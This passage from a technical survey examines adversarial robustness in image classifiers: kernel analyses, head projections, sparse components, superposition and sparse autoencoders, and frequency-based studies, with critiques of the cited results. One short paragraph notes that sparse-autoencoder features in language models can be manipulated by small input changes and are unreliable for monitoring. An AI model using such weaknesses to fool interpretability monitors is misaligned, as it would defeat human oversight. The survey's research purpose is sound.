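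distance(Θ, Θ′) = 1 − ⟨Θ, Θ′⟩ / ( ‖Θ‖ · ‖Θ′‖ )

Here ⟨Θ, Θ′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance ignores the overall size of the kernels.

In both networks the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. With adversarial training it rotated further but settled after a few epochs. With standard training its norm kept growing and ended orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should be more conservative in treating images as similar, which would keep the kernel values small.

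They also tracked how much of the kernel lay in its 20 largest eigenvalues:

concentration = (λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Adversarial training raised this share well above its level in standard training and kept it there. The 20 leading eigenvectors also rotated more than in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that adversarial training both changes the robust features and gives them more weight.

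The inference depends on the leading eigenvectors being the robust ones, which the map shows only for fixed kernels. Applying the two scores to the eigenvectors of the adversarially trained kernel would test this directly. The type of attack also seems to matter, because on MNIST the concentration fell below its level in standard training when the training examples came from FGSM instead of PGD.

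Because the kernel settles so early, they also tried freezing it partway through adversarial training by replacing the network with its linear approximation and continuing to train that adversarially. Training didn't collapse, but progress stalled, and earlier freezing left a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The later, slower changes in the kernel therefore contribute to robustness too.

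### Projecting the head onto selected directions

Singh and colleagues applied a similar idea to the penultimate layer of finite, trained networks. Their method, Robust Feature Inference, edits only the head. Write φ(x) for the penultimate vector and β for the head's weights for one class, so that the class score is βᵀφ(x). The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. Singh and colleagues call the result the feature covariance, although they don't subtract the mean first.
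2. Compute its eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ.
3. For each class, give every eigenvector the score λ(βᵀu)² and keep the K eigenvectors with the highest scores.
4. Combine the lists for all classes, and replace each β by its projection onto the directions in the combined list.

With ten classes and K = 10, the combined list contains 10 to 100 directions, depending on how many the classes share. The method needs no labels, unlike retraining the head, and the edited network takes no longer to run. Singh and colleagues set K to the number of classes because the eigenvalues drop sharply after that point.

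They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, attacking the edited network itself with 40 steps of PGD in ℓ∞ and 100 steps in ℓ2. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, on the "robust" dataset | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
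| Adversarial, PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16% → 84.91% | 40.12% → 42.33% | 55.18% → 56.68% |

The edit doesn't make a standard network robust. It lowers clean accuracy by 6.75 percentage points, and the ℓ∞ attack still succeeds on more than 95% of images. For the adversarially trained networks, the gains are between 0.4 and 2.2 points, and clean accuracy falls slightly.

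Even these gains are uncertain, because PGD missed many adversarial examples. When Singh and colleagues tested the original networks on images made to attack the edited ones, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 34.80%, compared with 42.20% under direct attack. For the network trained with the Carlini–Wagner loss, an alternative to cross-entropy, it fell from about 40% to 3.92%. The transferred images stay within the same perturbation budget, so the original networks were less robust than their scores in the table, and PGD may have missed just as many adversarial examples on the edited ones. Singh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the edited network is stronger. Using smaller steps also raised the edited standard network's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 4.35% to 9.73%, a larger change than the gain from the edit.

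AutoAttack is a better test. On a large network adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images, the edit at K = 10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.69% to 89.60%. However, accuracy was only 60.21% under FAB alone, which is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the AutoAttack figure should be no higher than that and the gain no more than 0.7 points. On a stronger network, robust accuracy barely changed at K = 10, going from 67.31% to 67.29%. Searching over values of K raised it to 67.50%.

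### What the score measures

The direction u contributes (βᵀu)(uᵀφ) to the class score, and the score λ(βᵀu)² is the average square of that contribution. This average therefore depends on the activations for clean images and on the head, but not on how far an attacker can move the activations.

Singh and colleagues justify it with a lower bound on robust usefulness. They assume that the label equals the class score plus independent noise, and that the penultimate vector moves by at most L for each unit of change in the image. For a projection M of the penultimate vector, the bound has the form

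clean term − L · ε · (size of β) · (typical size of the label)

L is a single number for the whole layer, so the subtracted part is the same for every projection. The directions that maximize the clean term therefore also maximize the bound, and the ranking does not reflect differences in sensitivity between directions.

Their Corollary 3.6 makes the consequence explicit. It defines the information in a feature as the average product of the label and the feature's contribution to the class score, which is an unstandardized form of usefulness. If the label y is βᵀφ plus noise, the information in direction u is

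E[ y · (βᵀu)(uᵀφ) ] = βᵀ E[φφᵀ] u · (uᵀβ) = λ(βᵀu)²

The second step uses E[φφᵀ]u = λu, so the robustness score and the information are the same number. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it explains why the edit reduces clean accuracy only slightly. But it also means that the score can't identify directions that are useful but non-robust. These directions score high because they are useful, so the method keeps them.

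For example, suppose a penultimate layer has two units, x₁ and 10x₂, computed from the inputs in the earlier worked example, and the head adds them with equal weight. On clean data, both units equal the label plus noise of variance one, so their activations have the same statistics, although x₂ is ten times as fragile. The average of φφᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum of the units, with eigenvalue 3, and their difference, with eigenvalue 1. The head uses only the sum, so the scores are 6 and 0. Projecting onto the higher-scoring direction leaves the classifier unchanged as x₁ + 10x₂, with a robust usefulness of −1.23 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

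If the second unit is instead 10x₃, which is pure noise, the eigenvectors are the two units themselves, with scores of 2 and 1. Keeping only the higher-scoring direction leaves x₁ and raises robust usefulness from −2.32 to 0.35. The method can therefore remove fragile directions that contribute little to the class score. This could explain gains in real networks, where an attacker can exploit hundreds of minor directions. A comparison with projections onto the same number of directions, chosen by variance alone or at random, would show how much the score itself adds.

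For linear features of the pixels, Singh and colleagues calculate the subtracted part exactly, and there it does depend on the direction. An ℓ2 attack can move the contribution of a direction u by up to ε|βᵀu|. A direction with λ = 4 and βᵀu = 0.5 and another with λ = 0.25 and βᵀu = 2 both score 1, but an attacker can move the second contribution four times as far. In a deep network, the corresponding measurement is a PGD attack on uᵀφ for each eigenvector u, using the procedure for single neurons.

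### Sparse components and certified radii

Eigenvectors of the pixel covariance, also called principal components, usually give some weight to every pixel. This makes them vulnerable to an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, who can change all the pixels at once. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary components with sparse ones, in which most weights are zero.

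For a linear head they calculate the largest budget at which a given image is certain to keep its label. Let W be the matrix with one component per row and v the head's weights on the components. The classifier's pixel weights are then a = Wᵀv, and

certified radius = margin / ‖a‖∗

where the margin is the label times the classifier's output. This is the dual norm from Goh's formula, applied to one image instead of an average. If a dense and a sparse classifier have the same margin on an image, the one with the smaller dual norm has the larger radius.

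For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute pixel weights. Steunou and colleagues scale each component to a Euclidean length of 1 and, on MNIST, keep about 5% of its weights. At that length, a component with equal weights on all 784 pixels has an absolute sum of 28, compared with 6.2 for one with equal weights on 39 pixels. With the same margin, a classifier based on the sparse component alone would have a certified radius about 4.5 times as large.

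Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also shrinks the dual norm for ℓ2 attacks, but their scaling doesn't support this in general. Setting some weights to zero makes the remaining ones larger, since the component's length stays at 1. For ordinary components, which are orthogonal, a and v have the same Euclidean length. Sparse components can overlap, which can make a longer or shorter than v. They acknowledge that the radius depends on the margin, which sparsity doesn't guarantee.

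In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers took between 100 and 200 components as input. Clean accuracy was almost the same with ordinary and sparse components. On MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ lowered accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. The difference was even clearer under PGD and a variant with momentum. Sparse components also did better on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. With both kinds, using more components raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness.

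Under ℓ2 attacks, the two versions performed similarly on MNIST at small budgets but differed more at larger ones, and the sparse version was clearly better on airplanes and frogs. The certified radii don't explain this, because sparsity has no general effect on the ℓ2 norm and the exact formula doesn't cover a nonlinear head. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the sparse version had only a slight advantage.

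## Dictionary features and superposition

A layer of 512 units has at most 512 eigenvectors, all at right angles to one another. A network may store far more features than that by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, and found a link to adversarial examples in small networks. If the link holds in image classifiers, a feature can be fragile because of how the network stores it, even if the pattern it responds to is hard to change.

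### Interference between overlapping features

Their simplest model receives n feature values directly, compresses them into a smaller number m of hidden units, and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that stands for feature i. If the directions have length one, the model's reading of feature j, before the bias b and the ReLU, is

xⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of xᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

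The sum is the interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can then remove it.

Suppose a "wheel" direction has a dot product of 0.2 with each of ten other directions. An input that activates one of the ten at 1 produces a wheel reading of 0.2, which a bias of −0.2 cancels. An attacker who raises all ten from 0 to 0.3 produces a reading of 0.6 without changing the wheel feature itself, and 0.4 remains after the bias is added.

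Because the reading is linear in x, Goh's formula gives the largest shift an attacker can cause as ε times the dual norm of row j of WᵀW. Without overlap, this norm is 1. If n directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the norm for an ℓ2 attacker is √(n/m), or 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the reading much more, because it can change every coordinate of x by ε and make the effects of all the overlaps add up. If all 99 overlaps have the same size, about 0.2, the shift is about 21ε, compared with ε without overlap.

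In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a layer's activations h. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a standard form:

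z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)
h′ = W_dec z
loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The vector z has more entries than h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature, and zᵢ is that feature's activation. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to image patches in vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2.

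The resulting dictionary depends on λ, the dictionary size and the random starting weights. When Bereska and colleagues set λ too low, larger dictionaries kept splitting features into finer ones. A "truck" feature might become "truck from the front" and "truck from the side", each active on fewer images and less correlated with the label. Dictionary size alone can therefore change the distribution of scores in a layer.

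### Scoring a dictionary feature

The procedure for single neurons also works for zᵢ, but its scores can be misleading for rare features. Suppose a feature is 1 on 5% of truck images and 0 on all other images. It is active only on trucks, yet its usefulness is just 0.16 when half the images are trucks. An attacker can reduce its robust usefulness to zero by switching it on in 5% of non-truck images. These scores make the feature look weak and fragile even if it is hard to alter on most images. It is more informative to report how often the attacker can switch the feature on and how often they can switch it off.

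Most dictionary features are off on any given image, so, as with neurons, the attack should target the value before the ReLU.

The encoder itself can also add fragility. In a TopK autoencoder with k = 1, suppose two features have values of 2.00 and 1.95 before the selection. Lowering the first by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 swaps their order, so the first feature's activation drops from 2.00 to 0 although h has hardly changed. The classifier's head takes h as input, not z, so this swap need not affect the prediction.

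To separate the two sources of fragility, a researcher can record the projection of h onto the feature's decoder direction under the same attack. If zᵢ collapses while the projection barely changes, the fragility comes from the encoder. Attacking the projection directly then gives a robustness score for the direction itself.

Most direct evidence about the encoder comes from language models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current autoencoders aren't robust enough for reliable interpretation or monitoring. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that small input changes can manipulate dictionary features without substantially changing the model's activations.

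Fewer papers study vision models, and most of them address other questions. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) ranks features by a difference of means to detect attacked images, which measures a feature's response to an attack, not its worst case. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train some features to match named concepts, such as "beard", and use them to detect attacked images and test how stable the concepts are.

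Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether a dictionary captures an attack's effect on a network. They used a CLIP vision transformer and dictionaries of 49,152 features for its 768-dimensional activations. They took images that the model misclassified after an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.02, and replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Only 1–2% of the images regained the correct label at layers 2, 5 and 8, and 11% at layer 11. The dictionary features therefore capture most of the change that causes the misclassifications. At layer 11, the reconstruction also lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 percentage points, which makes that result harder to interpret.

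A high usefulness score doesn't show that the classifier relies on the feature. *SALVE* (2025) finds dictionary features with strongly class-specific average activations in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. But in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing selected features did not change an aircraft classifier's final predictions. The features still marked relevant parts of the image, since blurring the regions where they were active reduced the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did.

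### Changing superposition and robustness in a toy model

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to test whether superposition and adversarial robustness each affect the other.

The first experiment changed the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time, across 30 models. Models trained on sparser features represented more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks of 10% of the average input length. The trend had one dip, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then interferes with only one other, and that interference is negative, so the ReLU can remove it.

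Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used in the test. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparse inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through.

To test the other direction, they trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined, average interference was about half as large. The new models were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount. Elhage and colleagues had already reduced superposition with adversarial training, but removing it completely took attacks of 80% of the input length.

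Interference suggests a different account of non-robust features from that of Ilyas and colleagues. The wheel reading resembles Goh's mixture x₁ + 10x₃, so it faces the same objection, that networks trained on permuted labels could still classify clean images. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". This would explain the result only if the features that interfere with a class also help to predict it on clean images, which Gorton and Lewis don't test.

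### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only the effect of adversarial training on it. They fitted TopK autoencoders with k = 8, 16 and 32 to the activations of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. At a given k, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

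Adversarial training may instead concentrate the activations in fewer directions. If nearly all the variance lies along eight directions, a dictionary with one feature for each direction and one for its opposite can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly at k = 8. Reconstruction error would then be low whether or not the original network had much superposition. Standardizing the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, doesn't rule this out. Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar concentration in the neural tangent kernel after adversarial training, so it is plausible here too.

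Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, the average number rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. This fits the idea that strong attacks exploit many overlaps at once. The increase could also mean that an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations needs more features to describe unusual ones. Gorton and Lewis didn't compare the attacks with random noise.

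Bereska and colleagues measured superposition differently and found that adversarial training can increase it. They calculated each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and then the effective number of features,

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

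In small networks, PGD training up to doubled F on two-class tasks and lowered it by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers, but the late increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by discarding features if they don't.

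The two sets of results may be compatible. Under this explanation, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet should lose features because the dataset's 1,000 classes leave it little spare capacity. The results also come from different measures, and a network could use more features overall while needing fewer for each image. Neither measure scores individual features, so a change in the number of features doesn't show whether the lost ones were non-robust.

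Individual features are hard to compare across networks because separately trained dictionaries have no matching entries. Bereska and colleagues propose training one dictionary on both a standard and an adversarially trained network, which could show whether robust networks modify old features or replace them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trains autoencoders on a vision transformer's penultimate layer to study how adversarial training affects its representations.

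Stevinson and colleagues could control superposition in one part of a real classifier. They inserted a narrow layer before the head of a vision transformer, which forced the directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to overlap. They then measured how far each attack pushed the score of every class other than the original and the target, and correlated this with the push that the overlaps in the head predict. The attacks used ε = 2/255 in ℓ∞:

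| Width of the layer | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The high correlation at width 2 is partly a result of the small width. All ten scores depend on only two numbers, so an attack that moves those numbers towards the target class will shift the other scores in roughly the predicted pattern, whatever made the network vulnerable.

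The last column is more informative. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 reduced the overlap between class directions to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this small gain that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. The result also shows that overlap in the head isn't what limits robustness here, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. In their toy classifier, by contrast, giving every class its own dimension removed adversarial examples. They claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

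In their account, robustness also depends on how the network encodes a feature. The same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that separate the classes, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Since the overlap can be any size, this gives no reason to expect separate groups of robust and fragile features.

### An experiment with two groups built in

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. The experiment again used 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0, labelling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling them non-robust. A feature counted as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01.

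Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels. At the two highest levels, standard training dropped none, so the small features were worth storing when there was no attacker.

This outcome is unsurprising given the feature sizes. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or about 1 to 1.4. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, so a budget of 1 is enough to add 25 of them at full strength. An active large feature is at least 4.7, well above the budget. Dropping a small feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a large one.

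The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can find a division that is already in the data. It can't show that the features of real images divide in the same way, because Elimadi created the two groups with a 30-fold gap between them and no features in between. The task is also reconstruction rather than classification, so there are no class labels, and the features have no usefulness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that calling the features robust and non-robust is only an approximation.

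An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests otherwise. All 100 features had the same distribution, yet adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. Elimadi attributes the difference to distinct classes of feature, but this experiment's data had no such classes. Evidently, a model with limited capacity can keep some features and discard others that are no less robust.

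A more revealing test would spread the scaling factors evenly between 0.2 and 6.0. Adversarial training might still drop every feature below some size, much as the adversarially trained MNIST classifier gave no weight to pixels below a threshold set by ε. If that cutoff changed with the attack budget, it would come from the training method rather than from a gap between two kinds of feature.

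## Image frequency, predictiveness and sensitivity

Image frequencies depend only on the pixels, so researchers can score the same ones in every network, unlike neurons, eigenvectors and dictionary features, which differ between networks. A common hypothesis is that non-robust features are high frequencies, the fine detail that people barely notice. If this were true, blurring an image would remove most of what an attacker exploits.

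### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform writes an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. Each wave has a direction and a frequency, the number of cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine detail such as fur. The finest wave has 16 cycles across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 112 across a typical 224-pixel ImageNet image, so 16 cycles is a high frequency on CIFAR-10 but a fairly low one on ImageNet. Some papers instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which splits an image into similar patterns.

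The weight of each wave is a linear feature of the pixels, so Goh's formula applies. If all waves have the same ℓ2 norm, an ℓ2 attacker can shift each weight by the same amount. But photographs vary much less along high-frequency waves, so the same shift is more standard deviations there, as it was for the faint input x₂ in the earlier worked example. This is the best argument for equating high-frequency features with non-robust ones, and it agrees with Goh's plot of singular vectors.

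It doesn't settle the matter, because a single wave predicts little. Moving an object by half a wavelength flips the sign of its contribution, so the average over many photographs is close to zero. A network can still combine many waves nonlinearly. Researchers therefore take a whole band of frequencies and make two measurements:

- Predictiveness is a network's accuracy when the images contain only that band.
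- Sensitivity is the error rate when a perturbation contains only that band.

### Accuracy with part of the spectrum

Low and high image frequencies can each predict the label. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With only low frequencies, the images looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy exceeded 30%. With only high frequencies, accuracy reached about 50%, even though the images were nearly invisible to people.

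Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also trained on filtered images but tested on the originals. They split the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images at a distance r from zero frequency and trained a ResNet-18 on one part. These are the test accuracies:

| Cut-off r | Trained on low frequencies only | Trained on high frequencies only |
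|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalize much better, but their design exaggerates the difference. Most of the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies, so a network trained on high frequencies is tested on images full of content that was absent from its training data. Its accuracy is near the 10% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that high frequencies carry no information about the class.

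A network can also depend heavily on high frequencies that add little accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest quarter of the DCT patterns. It scored 89.67% on the original test images, about three points less than with ordinary training. But a network trained on the original images scored only 27.45% on the filtered ones.

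Wang and colleagues found that networks learn low frequencies first, much as kernels first learn functions with large eigenvalues. After one epoch, their network correctly classified about 40% of training images filtered at r = 4. They argue that it later learns high frequencies because these lower the loss further.

### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity one wave at a time:

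1. Pick a horizontal and a vertical frequency (i, j), and build the wave U with those frequencies and length one.
2. Choose a size v and add +vU or −vU, at random, to each colour channel of a test image.
3. Repeat for many images and record the error rate.
4. Do the same for every (i, j) and plot the error rates as a grid of colours, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

The result is a Fourier heat map. The wave isn't adapted to the image, so the map doesn't measure a worst case, as the sensitivity of a feature does. The perturbations are also large. On CIFAR-10, v was 4, eight times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

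On CIFAR-10, the standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. In a second test, Yin and colleagues added random noise of norm 8 from a narrow band around zero frequency, and the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

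They used this to explain why adversarial training helps with some ordinary image corruptions and hurts with others. Noise and blur mostly alter high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes alter low ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities of each corruption:

| Images | Standard | Trained with Gaussian noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
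| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, fog fits the explanation better than contrast does. Fog lowers its accuracy by 14.6 points from its accuracy on clean images, compared with 6.3 points for the standard network. Contrast changes lower it by 10.3 points, compared with 14.0, so it is less accurate than the standard network on those images because its clean accuracy is lower.

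A further experiment showed the limits of describing a perturbation by its frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average spectrum as fog but combined the frequencies differently. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A frequency band contains many possible features, and a network can be robust to some changes within it and not to others.

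*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses heat maps to compare pruned CIFAR-10 networks, and counts a wave as low-frequency if |i| + |j| is at most 8. Other papers use different cutoffs, so the meaning of "high-frequency" varies between papers.

### The smallest change that flips the label

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used attacks instead of fixed waves. For each image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change within a frequency band that flips the network's label, and called the size of that change the margin. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary between classes as flat and steps towards it. Like PGD, it can miss smaller changes that also flip the label.

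On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were roughly even across the spectrum. The ImageNet result is the opposite of what the high-frequency hypothesis predicts, because an attacker needs a smaller change at low frequencies than at high ones.

In the ImageNet heat map that Yin and colleagues published, the standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This seems to conflict with the findings of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, but much of what they call high-frequency lies outside the map, which covers only the central 63 × 63 waves and stops at 31 cycles per image out of a possible 112.

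To test whether the data or the architecture sets the margins, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern wasn't the exact reverse of the original. Removing the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images made the margins at those frequencies large. They conclude that a network creates boundaries only along directions that help distinguish the training classes.

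They checked this directly on artificial data in which one of 100 directions separated two classes and the rest contained noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 102 within three random directions at right angles to it, and 28 within three random directions chosen without that restriction. The margin of 28 is lower than 102 because unrestricted random directions overlap slightly with the informative one. When they measured image classifiers along random directions instead of DCT patterns, the differences between bands disappeared. The DCT isn't perfectly aligned with the features either, and they expect that a better basis would show a sharper change from small margins to large ones. The gradual change across frequencies is therefore only weak evidence for a continuous range of features.

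Adversarial training raised margins at all frequencies, and most at high frequencies on all three datasets. Two results suggest that this was not simply the network discarding fragile features. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the network stopped using high-frequency features even though the training perturbations had hardly any high-frequency content.

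Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced such a side effect with artificial data in which either of two features could separate the classes, the first with a straight boundary and the second with an alternating pattern. The network nearly ignored the first feature when its size was below 0.2 and used only that feature when its size was above 0.5. Every network classified all test examples correctly. A small change in the training data can therefore make a network abruptly drop a feature, even if the attack never touched that feature.

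### Differences between datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. They modified PGD so that each step transforms the gradient with the DCT, zeroes all frequencies outside a chosen band and transforms it back. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with ℓ∞ perturbations, using ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

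On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. This reversal didn't occur on the other two datasets, where the gradients of standard networks already lay mainly at low to middle frequencies and adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. VGG-16, a different architecture, showed the same gradient pattern. In these ℓ∞ attacks, taking the sign of the filtered gradient leaks some of the perturbation into other frequencies, so the bands aren't strictly separate. ℓ2 attacks avoid this leakage, and the gradients under them showed the same differences between datasets.

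The datasets also differed in how much accuracy depended on each band. Maiya and colleagues trained networks while randomly deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest of four bands. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. Much of the evidence for the high-frequency hypothesis came from CIFAR-10, where the hypothesis holds best.

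They then varied how much of the training perturbation came from low frequencies. If high-frequency features caused most of the vulnerability, training against high-frequency perturbations should help most. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies generally made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet fell sharply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the larger datasets therefore comes largely from low and middle frequencies.

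Maiya and colleagues also present their results as contradicting Yin and colleagues, since networks they trained on low-frequency attacks did resist such attacks. The two papers agree more than this suggests, because the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise also became more robust to low-frequency waves and failed only on fog itself.

Attackers can still exploit low frequencies after adversarial training. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD, the perturbations were spread evenly over the spectrum for a standard network but were mostly low-frequency, like photographs, for an adversarially trained one. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) cites a finding that leading defenses were nearly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks.

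Recent work supports the view that the frequencies a network relies on depend on the dataset. Frequency analysis now covers vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, as in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025). *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations. A standard vision transformer on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network did. The ImageNet transformer still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer or a linear classifier on a diffusion model's features did. The analysis rescales all the spectra to the same range, so it compares only their shapes.

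*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines neurally guided networks, whose training draws on brain data. It correlates changes in their reliance on each frequency band with their gains in robustness and finds that the two are dissociated. This suggests that a network can become more robust without a matching shift in the frequencies it uses.

### Smooth filters

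A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides over the image. In a smooth filter, neighbouring weights are similar, so the filter averages nearby pixels and cancels fine detail. Wang and colleagues compared pictures of first-layer filters and judged those of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to be smoother.

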